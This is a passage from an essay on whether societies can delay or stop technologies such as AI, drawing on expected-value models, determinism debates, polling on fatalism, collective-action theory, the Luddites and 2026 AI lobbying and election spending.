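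The break-even chance is A divided by E. As before, each of the million office workers can join a binding campaign for $100. Suppose the campaign will secure protective rules if they start now. If they wait and the technology works, each loses an extra $2,000 before the rules arrive, so the break-even chance is 5 percent. A worker who puts q at 3 percent expects her $100 to save her $60, so she waits. A worker with Fermi's 10 percent expects to save $200, so she campaigns, even though she thinks the technology will probably fail.

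The answer depends heavily on E. If delay costs $500, Fermi's 10 percent is too low to justify acting, and the workers should wait unless q exceeds 20 percent. If it costs $20,000, they should act if q exceeds 0.5 percent. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about waiting, because one thinks mistakes will be easy to correct.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is usually better to wait before working on a technology's risks. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects AI to develop as most technologies have, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement and problems that people mostly solve as they appear. For example, if a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to collect passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. Hanson argues that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and nobody yet knows this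 about future AI. He also argues that money invested now will pay for more analysis later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allows for exceptions, such as when a choice has to be made unusually early, but he wants an argument that AI is one of them.

His two reasons for waiting can change the result. Suppose the technology is 20 years away. At 5 percent interest, the $100 spent on acting now would have grown to $265 by then. Suppose too that early rules, written with little knowledge of the technology, have only a one-in-four chance of addressing the right problem. With q at 10 percent and E at $2,000, acting now saves 0.1 × 0.25 × $2,000, or $50, which is far less than $265, so the workers should keep their money and wait.

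If lock-in raises E to $20,000, though, the same badly aimed rules save $500 and are worth having. Hanson's case therefore rests mainly on E being small. He thinks E could be large only if progress were "lumpy", with a few breakthroughs putting one developer far ahead of the rest, and he sees little sign of that in the history of innovation. Several AI companies have models of similar ability, which fits his view. But lock-in can happen without a sudden breakthrough. Cars improved gradually and came from many competing makers, and people still rebuilt cities around them. Such lock-in is the late half of the Collingridge dilemma, and competition may make it worse, because a firm that holds back while its customers are forming habits loses those customers.

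Waiting also works only if the warning comes early enough. Hahn and Strassmann published their evidence on 6 January 1939, and the French paper appeared on 18 March. Physicists who waited for proof that uranium could split had ten weeks to agree on secrecy, and they failed. Hanson's own forecast doesn't leave very long either. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. A decade is long enough to fix a taxi scheduler, but the United States took seven decades to get lead out of petrol.

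A sceptic can also support something smaller than a full campaign. Suppose that for $10 each, the workers could make developers report what they are building and agree in advance which results would trigger limits, and that this would halve the $2,000 cost of delay. For the worker who puts q at 3 percent, the expected saving is 0.03 × $1,000, or $30. That is more than $10, so she should pay for it, even though she was right to refuse the $100 campaign.

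### Sceptics who want restraint anyway

Someone can doubt that the most ambitious version of a technology will work and still object to the version that exists. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he still wants someone to intervene against the companies pursuing it. He calls OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack reckless and expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are. In the model, a sceptic's q is low for a machine she doubts anyone can build, but 1 for harm that has already happened.

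Many opponents of data centres likewise have reasons that don't depend on whether AI succeeds. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs. Someone who expects the AI boom to collapse may have an extra reason to object, since local customers could be left paying for power lines after the company that needed them has gone.

These sceptics and people who fear superintelligence may both support a law to slow the largest AI companies, but the two groups want different things from it. Newport would be content if the companies followed ordinary safety rules and focused on useful products. People who expect those products to lead to a machine nobody can control would want the law to stay in force even then.

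## Why do people believe a technology cannot be stopped?

Unlike sceptics, fatalists expect the technology to work. They often mix three separate claims: that someone will eventually build the technology, that nobody can delay it, and that they can do nothing about it themselves. The Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job went from saying he was powerless to saying AI was inevitable in two sentences.

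A technology that will eventually be built can still be delayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone builds a certain technology, if nobody has already. Someone will almost certainly build it eventually, after ten years on average. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 2 percent, someone will still almost certainly build it, but the average wait rises to 50 years, and the chance that it exists within 20 years falls from 88 percent to 33 percent. A 60-year-old who wants to live out her life without the technology has good reason to support the treaty, even though it will almost certainly fail in the end.

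The eventual arrival of a technology doesn't make individuals powerless either. A minister whose signature brings the treaty into force has done a great deal, even if the technology will still come. For most people, "I can do nothing" may be close to the truth. But a worker in the earlier example would be wrong to conclude from her own weakness that a million colleagues together were just as weak. The inference works only in the other direction, since if nobody can delay a technology, she can't either.

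### Technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mostly adapts to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios about AI and human extinction, describes a strong form in which that logic also determines how society changes. In weaker forms, technology only narrows a society's choices or makes some of them much more likely.

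Scholars mostly use "determinist" as a criticism. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to keep what was useful in determinism by sorting the claims made under its name. Some concern autonomy, or how far technology develops outside anyone's control, and only these support fatalism. Others concern social shaping, or how far technology changes the society that uses it. A person can accept one kind of claim and reject the other. Langdon Winner, for example, thought that cars had remade cities but did not conclude that nobody could have chosen otherwise.

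Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they often study technology at different scales. A historian who follows one company for five years will see engineers quarrel and investors change their minds, and will conclude that the product could easily have turned out differently. Another who compares continents over a thousand years will see one society after another adopt metal tools and writing.

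Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism to explain why technology might look autonomous on the larger scale. Societies may choose any technology, but those that choose weaker weapons or less productive machines tend to lose wars and markets to those that don't. The losers then copy their rivals or disappear, so competition can push every society down the same path even if none of them wanted to take it. Japan's rulers could restrict guns while few foreigners threatened them. But after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army on Western lines within a few decades.

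The theory that rivalry pushes firms and states to adopt new technologies is the best theoretical support for fatalism, because it gives a mechanism. Even people who reject fatalism face rivalry as a serious obstacle to stopping a technology. But the theory covers only technologies that give their owners an advantage, and only while rivals are free to compete. For example, it gives no reason to expect human cloning, which would not help a country win a war or capture a market.

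*Why do we need social singularity?* grants that determinism is useful for forecasting because it draws attention to physical limits, such as the energy AI systems need, and to the likely paths of progress. But it argues that determinists leave out the part people and institutions play in deciding whether and how a society adopts a technology.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version of the claim that someone will eventually build a given technology. His *technological completion conjecture* holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

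People who believe a technology cannot be stopped argue that neglect rarely lasts. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, progress in other fields may open an indirect one, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Heritable gene editing, for example, became possible without anyone having to fund a programme to edit babies. The CRISPR method that He Jiankui used on embryos came out of research into how bacteria defend themselves against viruses.

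Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. People who want a permanent halt are hoping for the second, and the conjecture does not prove that it cannot happen. Bostrom accepts that a reader might find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

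Even if the conjecture is true, it gives fatalism little support, because it includes no dates and is as compatible with superintelligence in 2500 as in 2030. Bostrom says that funding decisions can make some capabilities arrive sooner than others, and that a technology's effects may depend on the order in which societies develop it and on the laws in force at the time. He also points out that a society can obtain a capability without using it. Several countries have had hydrogen bombs for decades, and none has used one in war.

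### Was slowing AI dismissed too quickly?

Fatalism about AI was common even among people who thought it might kill everyone. In 2022 Grace described a circle of AI safety researchers who had spent about 15 years trying to design a superhuman machine that would be reliably good. When that proved hard, many of them still dismissed slowing AI down because it would require coordinating too many people. Grace objected that they met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political difficulties, which might be no larger, as a reason to stop thinking.

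She also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

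The vaccine ban is the better example because a regulator imposed it out of caution, whereas nobody was holding penicillin back. Penicillin's history shows that a valuable technology can be delayed when hardly anyone is working on it, but many people are working on AI.

Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. She replies that governments obstruct such research all the time. Later polls have also weakened his premise, at least about voters. Grace also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that restraint by every powerful developer "just delays this time limit", since weaker ones would catch up within a few years. He thus accepts that delay is possible, and Grace thinks even a year or two could be valuable, because some of the world's eight billion people might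 solve the problem in that time and because public opinion can shift quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

She admits that she has little evidence for one of her more hopeful guesses, that persuading about ten leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. By September 2026 major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so her guess may soon be tested.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made a related complaint about academic research on human extinction. Most scholars in this field think new technologies account for most of the danger, yet, as a later version of the paper points out, they rarely ask how to stop those technologies. Many instead recommend *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. Cremer and Kemp see no reason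 to think this is easier than a ban. Somebody would have to predict which unbuilt technologies will be dangerous and then adjust the speed of many connected fields worldwide, whereas a ban can be much cruder.

Determinism, Dafoe's theory of competition and doubts about whether control is practical may all lead researchers not to consider stopping a technology as an option. It is also unclear whether these researchers think that nobody can halt technology or that nobody should. Someone who regards a highly technological future as humanity's purpose would have a motive to conclude that halting it is impossible.

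Their historical examples are mixed. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty then banned hostile weather modification and seems to have curtailed research. But it was never clear that the American effort had worked, so governments may not have given up much. They also argue that early factory owners chose steam engines over water mills, even though water mills were more reliable and efficient, because steam engines could be placed in cities full of people desperate for work. Dafoe could reply that the owners were competing for profit and that competition still determined which machine won.

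### Who gains from talk of inevitability?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the belief spreads because it is useful to people who sell AI. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives predict human-level AI within five to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify huge investments and late enough to delay accountability. The prediction helps make itself true because investors fund technology that seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments hold off regulating in case they handicap their own firms.

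According to *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026), the journalist Karen Hao has documented how AI companies' claims that the technology is inevitable close off debate and protect a few of these companies from having to answer for their decisions.

Some of this talk is also inconsistent. Molnar quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." That warning makes sense only if someone can slow AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, separates two ideas that often appear together. Determinists think that technology drives social change. Believers in techno-supremacy also think that this change is progress and that technology is the best way to solve any problem. People who hold both views don't want to stop AI, so they have little reason to check whether anyone could.

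The motives of firms that call AI inevitable don't show whether it can be stopped, because a firm may profit from the claim and still be right. O'Sullivan's point about self-fulfilling predictions is more useful. If AI is hard to stop partly because investors and officials believe that it is, it would become easier to stop if they changed their minds.

Companies are probably not the only source of the belief. Dotson (2015) looks for it in daily life, where constraints shape how people think about technology. A woman whose bank, employer and children's school all assume that she has a smartphone could not realistically refuse to have one, and she may well expect the next technology to be just as hard to refuse.

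People who believe a technology cannot be stopped may still act to limit its harms. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) objects that critics inside computing who accept AI as inevitable only try to moderate or delay its harms. That is a loss for anyone who wants AI halted, but more people want it slowed or shaped, and moderation and delay are most of what they are asking for.

### How common is the belief?

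Pollsters have mostly asked whether people feel they have personal control over a technology, rather than whether they think society could stop it. In their 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 percent of US adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30 percent thought they had some, and only 13 percent thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control had risen by six percentage points in a year. Someone who rightly thinks they have no say in whether their insurer uses AI may still believe that Congress could forbid it.

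Poll questions about government come closer to measuring the belief that AI cannot be stopped. In Fox News polls, 39 percent were confident in 2023 that the federal government could properly regulate AI, and 36 percent in 2026, according to RealClearPolling. But people who doubt their government may be judging the politicians in office. Someone convinced that AI cannot be stopped should give the same answer whoever is president and whichever level of government is in charge. Yet Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had come to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did, and the presidency had meanwhile passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one.

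People also keep asking for action. In May 2026, 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People who thought regulation was pointless would have little reason to call it urgent, although doing so takes no effort.

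A British survey that Grace quotes covered control over AI's development rather than its use, and respondents felt they had none. Some attributed this to the power of companies or the government, and others to some version of technological determinism. Only the determinists were clearly fatalists, because someone who blames the power of companies may think a stronger government could restrain them.

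Commentators sometimes infer fatalism from poll answers that don't show it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", and cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent said AI products made them nervous and 63 percent expected to use AI tools more. But people can expect to use AI more because they think nobody will stop it, which is different from thinking that nobody could. Outright fatalists are therefore probably fewer than the 57 percent who feel little control, though none of these questions measures fatalism directly.

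### How the belief changes behaviour

In the model from the first section, a fatalist stays at home because d, the change in the chance of stopping the technology, is close to zero. Psychologists have found that expecting an outcome can also change H, how much a person minds that outcome.

Before the US presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different forecasts of who would win, and asked how desirable they would find each candidate as president. Partisans rated a candidate as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. Nonpartisans, who cared less about the result, did not. In a second study, students reacted similarly to forecasts of a change in tuition fees, but only when the change was large. Kay and his colleagues concluded that people start to accept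 an outcome before it happens if it matters to them.

Polls about a technology may miss some fatalists. Someone who has decided that AI is unstoppable may come to say she doesn't much mind it, and the pollster would then count her as content.

Whether people accept or resent a change seems to depend heavily on how certain they are that it is coming. In experiments that Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons published in 2012, people read about a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit. Those who thought it was definitely coming viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who thought there was a small chance it would not happen viewed it less favourably.

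American opinion on AI looks more like resentment than acceptance. Kennedy and colleagues report that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Perhaps most people don't regard AI's spread as settled, or perhaps news about its harms outweighed any tendency to accept it.

People can also give in to something without coming to like it. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users about the data that marketers collect for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). They found that 84 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and 65 percent had come to accept that they had little. The researchers described the 58 percent who agreed with both statements as resigned. Companies had long argued instead that people willingly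 exchange their data for discounts and free services. In 2019 Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage resignation, for example with privacy policies that hardly anyone can understand.

In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to be resigned. The survey can't show that knowledge caused the resignation. If it did, a campaign that taught people how far AI had already spread could leave them better informed but fatalistic, and no more likely to act.

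The communication researcher Kim Witte described how fear might have the same result. In her 1992 model, developed for health campaigns, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the danger is and whether it could affect her. If it seems trivial, she ignores it. If it frightens her, she asks whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out. If so, she tries to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever raised it.

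On this account, fatalism can turn into something that looks like scepticism. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone, and that she can do nothing about it, may find it easier to decide that AI doesn't really work.

In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of many experiments on frightening health messages. People changed their behaviour most when a message was frightening and gave convincing advice about what to do, and became most defensive when it was frightening and offered little they could do. A larger 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues, covering about 27,000 people, also found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what they could do. But messages without such advice still worked somewhat, and the review found no conditions in which fear backfired. The evidence that advice makes frightening messages more effective is therefore stronger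 than the evidence that fear without advice leads to denial.

### From private choices to organised politics

None of these studies measured whether people joined a campaign. Kay and his colleagues asked for opinions about outcomes that their participants could hardly affect. Witte's model fits choices such as giving up smoking, which protects a smoker's own lungs whatever other smokers do. But an opponent of AI who follows all the advice she is given will still fail if too few others follow it. She therefore needs to believe that the group can succeed (group efficacy) as well as that she can do her part (self-efficacy). Seeing a group that has already won something is more likely to convince her that hers can succeed than reading a leaflet.

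Resignation over data may not carry over well either. An internet user faces the same decision hundreds of times, alone, and refusing usually means giving up the service, whereas voting on a ballot measure happens once and takes a few minutes. In 2020, 56 percent of California's voters approved a measure that strengthened their rights over personal data, though many of them had probably spent years clicking "accept" on terms they disliked. The American votes on data centres in November 2026 suggest that people who feel they have no control over AI will likewise vote to restrict it when they get the chance.

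Unwillingness to act may also cause fatalism. Someone who doesn't want to give up her Saturday for a march has a motive to believe that marching is useless. If many fatalists are like her, convincing them that marches work won't get them to march, because they will find another reason to stay at home. This may partly explain why the messages Anspach and Draguljić tested raised people's sense of efficacy but changed their behaviour only in limited contexts.

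Campaigners are trying to weaken the belief anyway. In May 2026 a group of researchers and journalists launched the AI Resist List, a database of lawsuits, strikes, protests and artworks against the AI industry, to show that the industry's expansion is not inevitable. Molnar, whose Refugee Law Lab supported the project, says the list does not claim that resistance always succeeds. Like the collections of abandoned technologies, the list can't show how often resistance succeeds.

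Some entries are mainly meant to make people think. For 12 hours, residents of Quilicura, a town on the edge of Santiago in Chile, used a website that looked like a chatbot to answer 25,000 prompts from 68 countries. Others led to specific gains. A Japanese union petitioned a labour commission in Tokyo to make IBM disclose the data that its AI used to help set wages, and the case ended with agreements in the union's favour. IBM's employees had not slowed AI, but they had gained some say over how it affected their pay.

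## Why do majorities lose to markets and organised interests?

A technology can spread through a country even if most people know about it, expect it to work and think the government could stop it. Many people may buy it even though they would prefer that nobody had it. Or the few people who profit from it may have more influence over the law than the majority who object.

### What a shopper can't say

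The economic historian Mokyr (1996) points out in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that a shopper can vote for a new product by buying it but has no good way to vote against it. If she doesn't buy it, its maker can't tell whether she is indifferent or would pay to see it disappear. She also can't control what other people buy, even when their purchases affect her.

Suppose ten of the hundred households in a street would each pay $100 for a doorbell camera that films passers-by, and the other ninety would each pay $20 to keep the street free of cameras. A street without cameras is worth $1,800 in total to the ninety, and the cameras are worth $1,000 in total to the ten. The maker has ten customers and sells ten cameras, although the households would have voted 90 to 10 against them. The ninety could offer to pay the ten not to buy, but each of the ninety would rather let the others pay, and people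 who never wanted a camera could demand money for not buying one.

### Users who would pay to be rid of a product

Unlike the ninety households, who don't own a camera, people in a *collective trap* use the product themselves. They use it because others do, though many would prefer that it did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 US college students.

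The researchers asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They would later draw a dollar amount at random, and she would receive the offer only if her answer implied that she would accept it, so a student who asked for more than she needed risked missing an offer she would have liked. They then asked how much she would need if they were also asking the other participants at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to receive, for all the participants, including her, to deactivate together.

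| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while others are asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On a campus with 1,000 TikTok users, the first row taken alone implies that the app is worth $55,000 to them over the four weeks, yet the same users would together pay $24,000 to be without it. Both figures can be right because the $55 per student measures what a student loses by leaving while her friends stay, and much of that loss exists only because they are there. Among students who wanted a platform gone but still used it, 40 percent of the TikTok users and 76 percent of the Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

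Students who stayed off the apps were still affected by them. Among those who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would pay something for everyone to leave it, and 56 percent of those who didn't use Instagram would pay something for everyone to leave Instagram. Bursztyn and his colleagues think the trap grows as more people join. The first members join because they like the platform, but each new member makes staying off it a little worse, until people join who were happier before it existed.

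The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid to switch it off for everyone, so the average of $6 reflects a minority with strong feelings. The share was 60 percent for TikTok, but when the researchers asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Some who would have paid may have wanted only a month's break from an app they would miss if it were gone for good. Students may also care more than older people about what their friends are doing online. But only 5 percent wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison because it has no social side, so the students were not simply hostile to apps.

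*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the academic version of the study, concludes that the two platforms benefit consumers by the standard measure but leave them worse off once the harm to non-users is included. A company that points to its millions of users has therefore shown only that they would rather not leave by themselves, not that they are glad the product exists.

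### AI that people did not ask for

Some people do not have even that much choice about AI. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports a survey of 1,741 voters in which people who avoided AI often complained that companies were forcing it on them through search engines and features they had not asked for. One woman had changed her search engine and personal email to get away from it. People of different ages and parties made this complaint, but Change Research gives no percentage for it, so the survey does not show how common it is. People can have even less choice at work, where some jobs require them to use AI.

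When a search company puts an AI summary above its results, a user who dislikes the summary has to accept it to get the results she wants. A switch to turn it off would solve her problem whatever other people did, so she isn't in a collective trap. A student who dislikes Instagram is in such a trap, because she can already quit but would miss out if other students stayed.

Chatbots are less clearly collective traps. Someone who asks one for a recipe gets the same recipe whether or not her neighbours use it, much as with Maps. But a job applicant may use a chatbot only because her rivals' letters have become more polished, and a translator may use one only because her clients now expect a day's work in an hour. If so, usage figures would overstate how many people welcome AI.

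### Few against many

People who can't refuse a technology as consumers can still ask the government to restrict it. Mancur Olson's argument about collective action, which explained why an individual office worker doesn't campaign for restrictions, also explains why companies campaign against them.

Suppose a proposed rule on AI would cost each of five companies $200 million and be worth $10 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that either side can shift the rule's chances of passing by 20 percentage points by spending $10 million on a campaign. A campaign against the rule is worth 0.2 × $200 million, or $40 million, to each company, so any one of them would pay the whole $10 million even if the other four paid nothing.

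A campaign for the rule is worth $400 million to the public, ten times as much, and would cost each adult only five cents. But one person's five cents would raise the rule's chances by a billionth, which is worth a millionth of a cent to her. If she thinks only of herself, she keeps her five cents. She will probably never find out that the rule exists, because learning about it isn't worth the effort to her, which is rational ignorance in Downs's sense.

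Companies can free-ride on each other too, but five companies can meet and see who hasn't paid their share. They also already employ lawyers and lobbyists, whereas the public would have to build an organisation first.

By this argument, the advantage goes to whichever side is smaller and has more at stake per person, and that has often been the side that wanted an invention stopped. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, uses Olson's reasoning to explain why good inventions fail. The consumers who would gain from cheaper goods are scattered, while the craftsmen who would lose their living may share a guild. In 1561 the city council of Nuremberg, influenced by a guild of metal turners, made the inventor of a better lathe promise not to sell it outside his craft. Later, German blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors joined forces to slow the spread of the car,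 and by 1914 Germans made and owned far fewer cars than the French or the British.

### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, bands of English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines. Many were knitters in Nottinghamshire, and others were Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand. They failed, even though they were close-knit groups of skilled men who stood to lose their trade and so, by Olson's reasoning, should have done well.

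According to History Cooperative, machine breakers wrecked machines to keep control over their work and to resist the factory system, and were not necessarily against all innovation. The Nottinghamshire knitters worked on knitting frames, a machine already two centuries old, and mostly attacked the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy stockings.

The croppers had also once had legal protection, because a statute of 1551 banned the gig mill, a machine that did part of their work. Employers and workers both lobbied Parliament over the ban, and Parliament repealed it in 1809. When the machine breaking began, the government sent 12,000 troops, and in 1812 Parliament made the offence punishable by death. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* puts the number of alleged Luddites hanged at sixty to seventy. It also claims that Britain was using more soldiers against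 the Luddites than against Napoleon on the Continent, which is probably a garbled version of a narrower comparison. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* says only that the force was larger than the army Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. By 1812 Wellington commanded several times that number.

Mokyr thinks that whether resistance succeeds depends on how much the opponents stand to lose, how concentrated the gains and losses are, and which side the authorities take. British workers resisted machines as workers elsewhere did, but he thinks Britain differed because its government consistently and vigorously backed the innovators. The government had several likely motives. It was fighting an expensive war and feared a revolution like the French one. Parliament was full of landowners, whose rents the machines did not threaten, and hardly any of the machine breakers could vote.

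The employers could also adapt more easily than the workers. Mokyr notes that people who own machines seldom fight a new technology, because they can buy it themselves. Mill owners in Lancashire who had depended on water power, for example, bought steam engines. A middle-aged cropper could not sell his skill and buy another, so he had strong reason to fight. Similarly, a publisher can subscribe to an AI translation service, but the translators who used to work for her cannot replace their skills as easily.

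The Luddites are a poor example of a majority that lost. Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that the mills made the average Briton better off through cheaper and better textiles, while the knitters and croppers were clearly worse off. Most people might have chosen the machines. The Luddites' defeat does show that a well-organised group can lose if the state opposes it. In the west of England, well-organised workers succeeded in resisting the machines, but the cloth industry there declined as other regions took its business.

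### Whose preferences become law?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how closely American policy follows what voters want. They checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposals within four years of pollsters asking about it between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the country, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups.

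The views of the rich and of interest groups both predicted which policy changes the government adopted. Once Gilens and Page took those into account, the views of people with middle incomes made almost no difference. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of the rich supported, and 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported.

People in the middle still often got what they wanted, because they often agreed with the rich. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that the two groups agree more than it seems, because they tend to rank proposals in the same order even when their levels of support differ. Suppose 60 percent of the rich and 45 percent of the middle support one proposal, while 40 percent of the rich and 25 percent of the middle support another. A government would prefer the first whether it listened only to the rich or only to the middle.

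*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, analyses the same 1,779 proposals. Majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 89.6 percent of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The rich were somewhat more successful at getting proposals adopted. The government adopted 37 percent of those that only the rich favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured. The University of Michigan's CPS Blog reports that, in Wlezien's analysis, proposals that only the poor favoured passed 18.6 percent of the time, less often than proposals that no income group favoured.

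These replies weaken the claim that the American middle class always loses to the rich, but they are less reassuring about technology. Enns and Branham's team compared income groups, so they did not overturn Gilens and Page's finding about interest groups, which include AI companies. Also, in 67 of its 87 victories, the middle class opposed a proposal that then failed. Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, and a new technology can usually go ahead without a law, so its opponents are the ones who need to pass one. When the middle class wanted something new that the rich did not, it failed about three times in four.

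The balance may also have shifted since 2002. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision let companies and unions spend without limit on elections. In a working paper, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) find that legislators then voted more in line with the preferences of the wealthy and less in line with those of less affluent people, especially on bills where the two groups disagreed.

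On AI, the rich may differ from everyone else mainly in degree. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes also leaned towards safety, but less strongly. Even this difference could matter, because Branham and his colleagues found that when majorities of both the rich and the middle class wanted a policy, it was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the rich wanted it more.

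### AI companies in the capitals

AI companies have won some fights over regulation and lost others. OpenAI raised its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8 million in 2024. That year California's legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers test the largest AI models for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it, though he gave reasons of his own. A year later he signed a milder law by Wiener, which mostly makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

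The industry did worse in Washington when it asked for something openly. Several large technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011 that business gets its way most easily on issues that few voters follow, and by the time of the Senate vote many people were following this one.

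### Election money in 2026

The month after that vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. It wants light national rules that would override stricter state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network's founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC rewarded friendly politicians in both parties and punished hostile ones.

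A rival network, Public First (separate from the polling firm of the same name), supports stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic and the company's co-founder Dario Amodei.

| Network | Position on regulation | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Strict | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

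These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, where its donations earned goodwill but did not change who won.

The networks took opposing sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and he lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his defeat to the technology industry's money. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much, so money alone can't explain the result.

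After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew from close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes this to a backlash among voters of both parties. According to Sledge's count, as relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

AI super PACs made their largest late bet in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission (the Republican arm of Leading the Future) and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million there supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs had backed also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against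 regulation.

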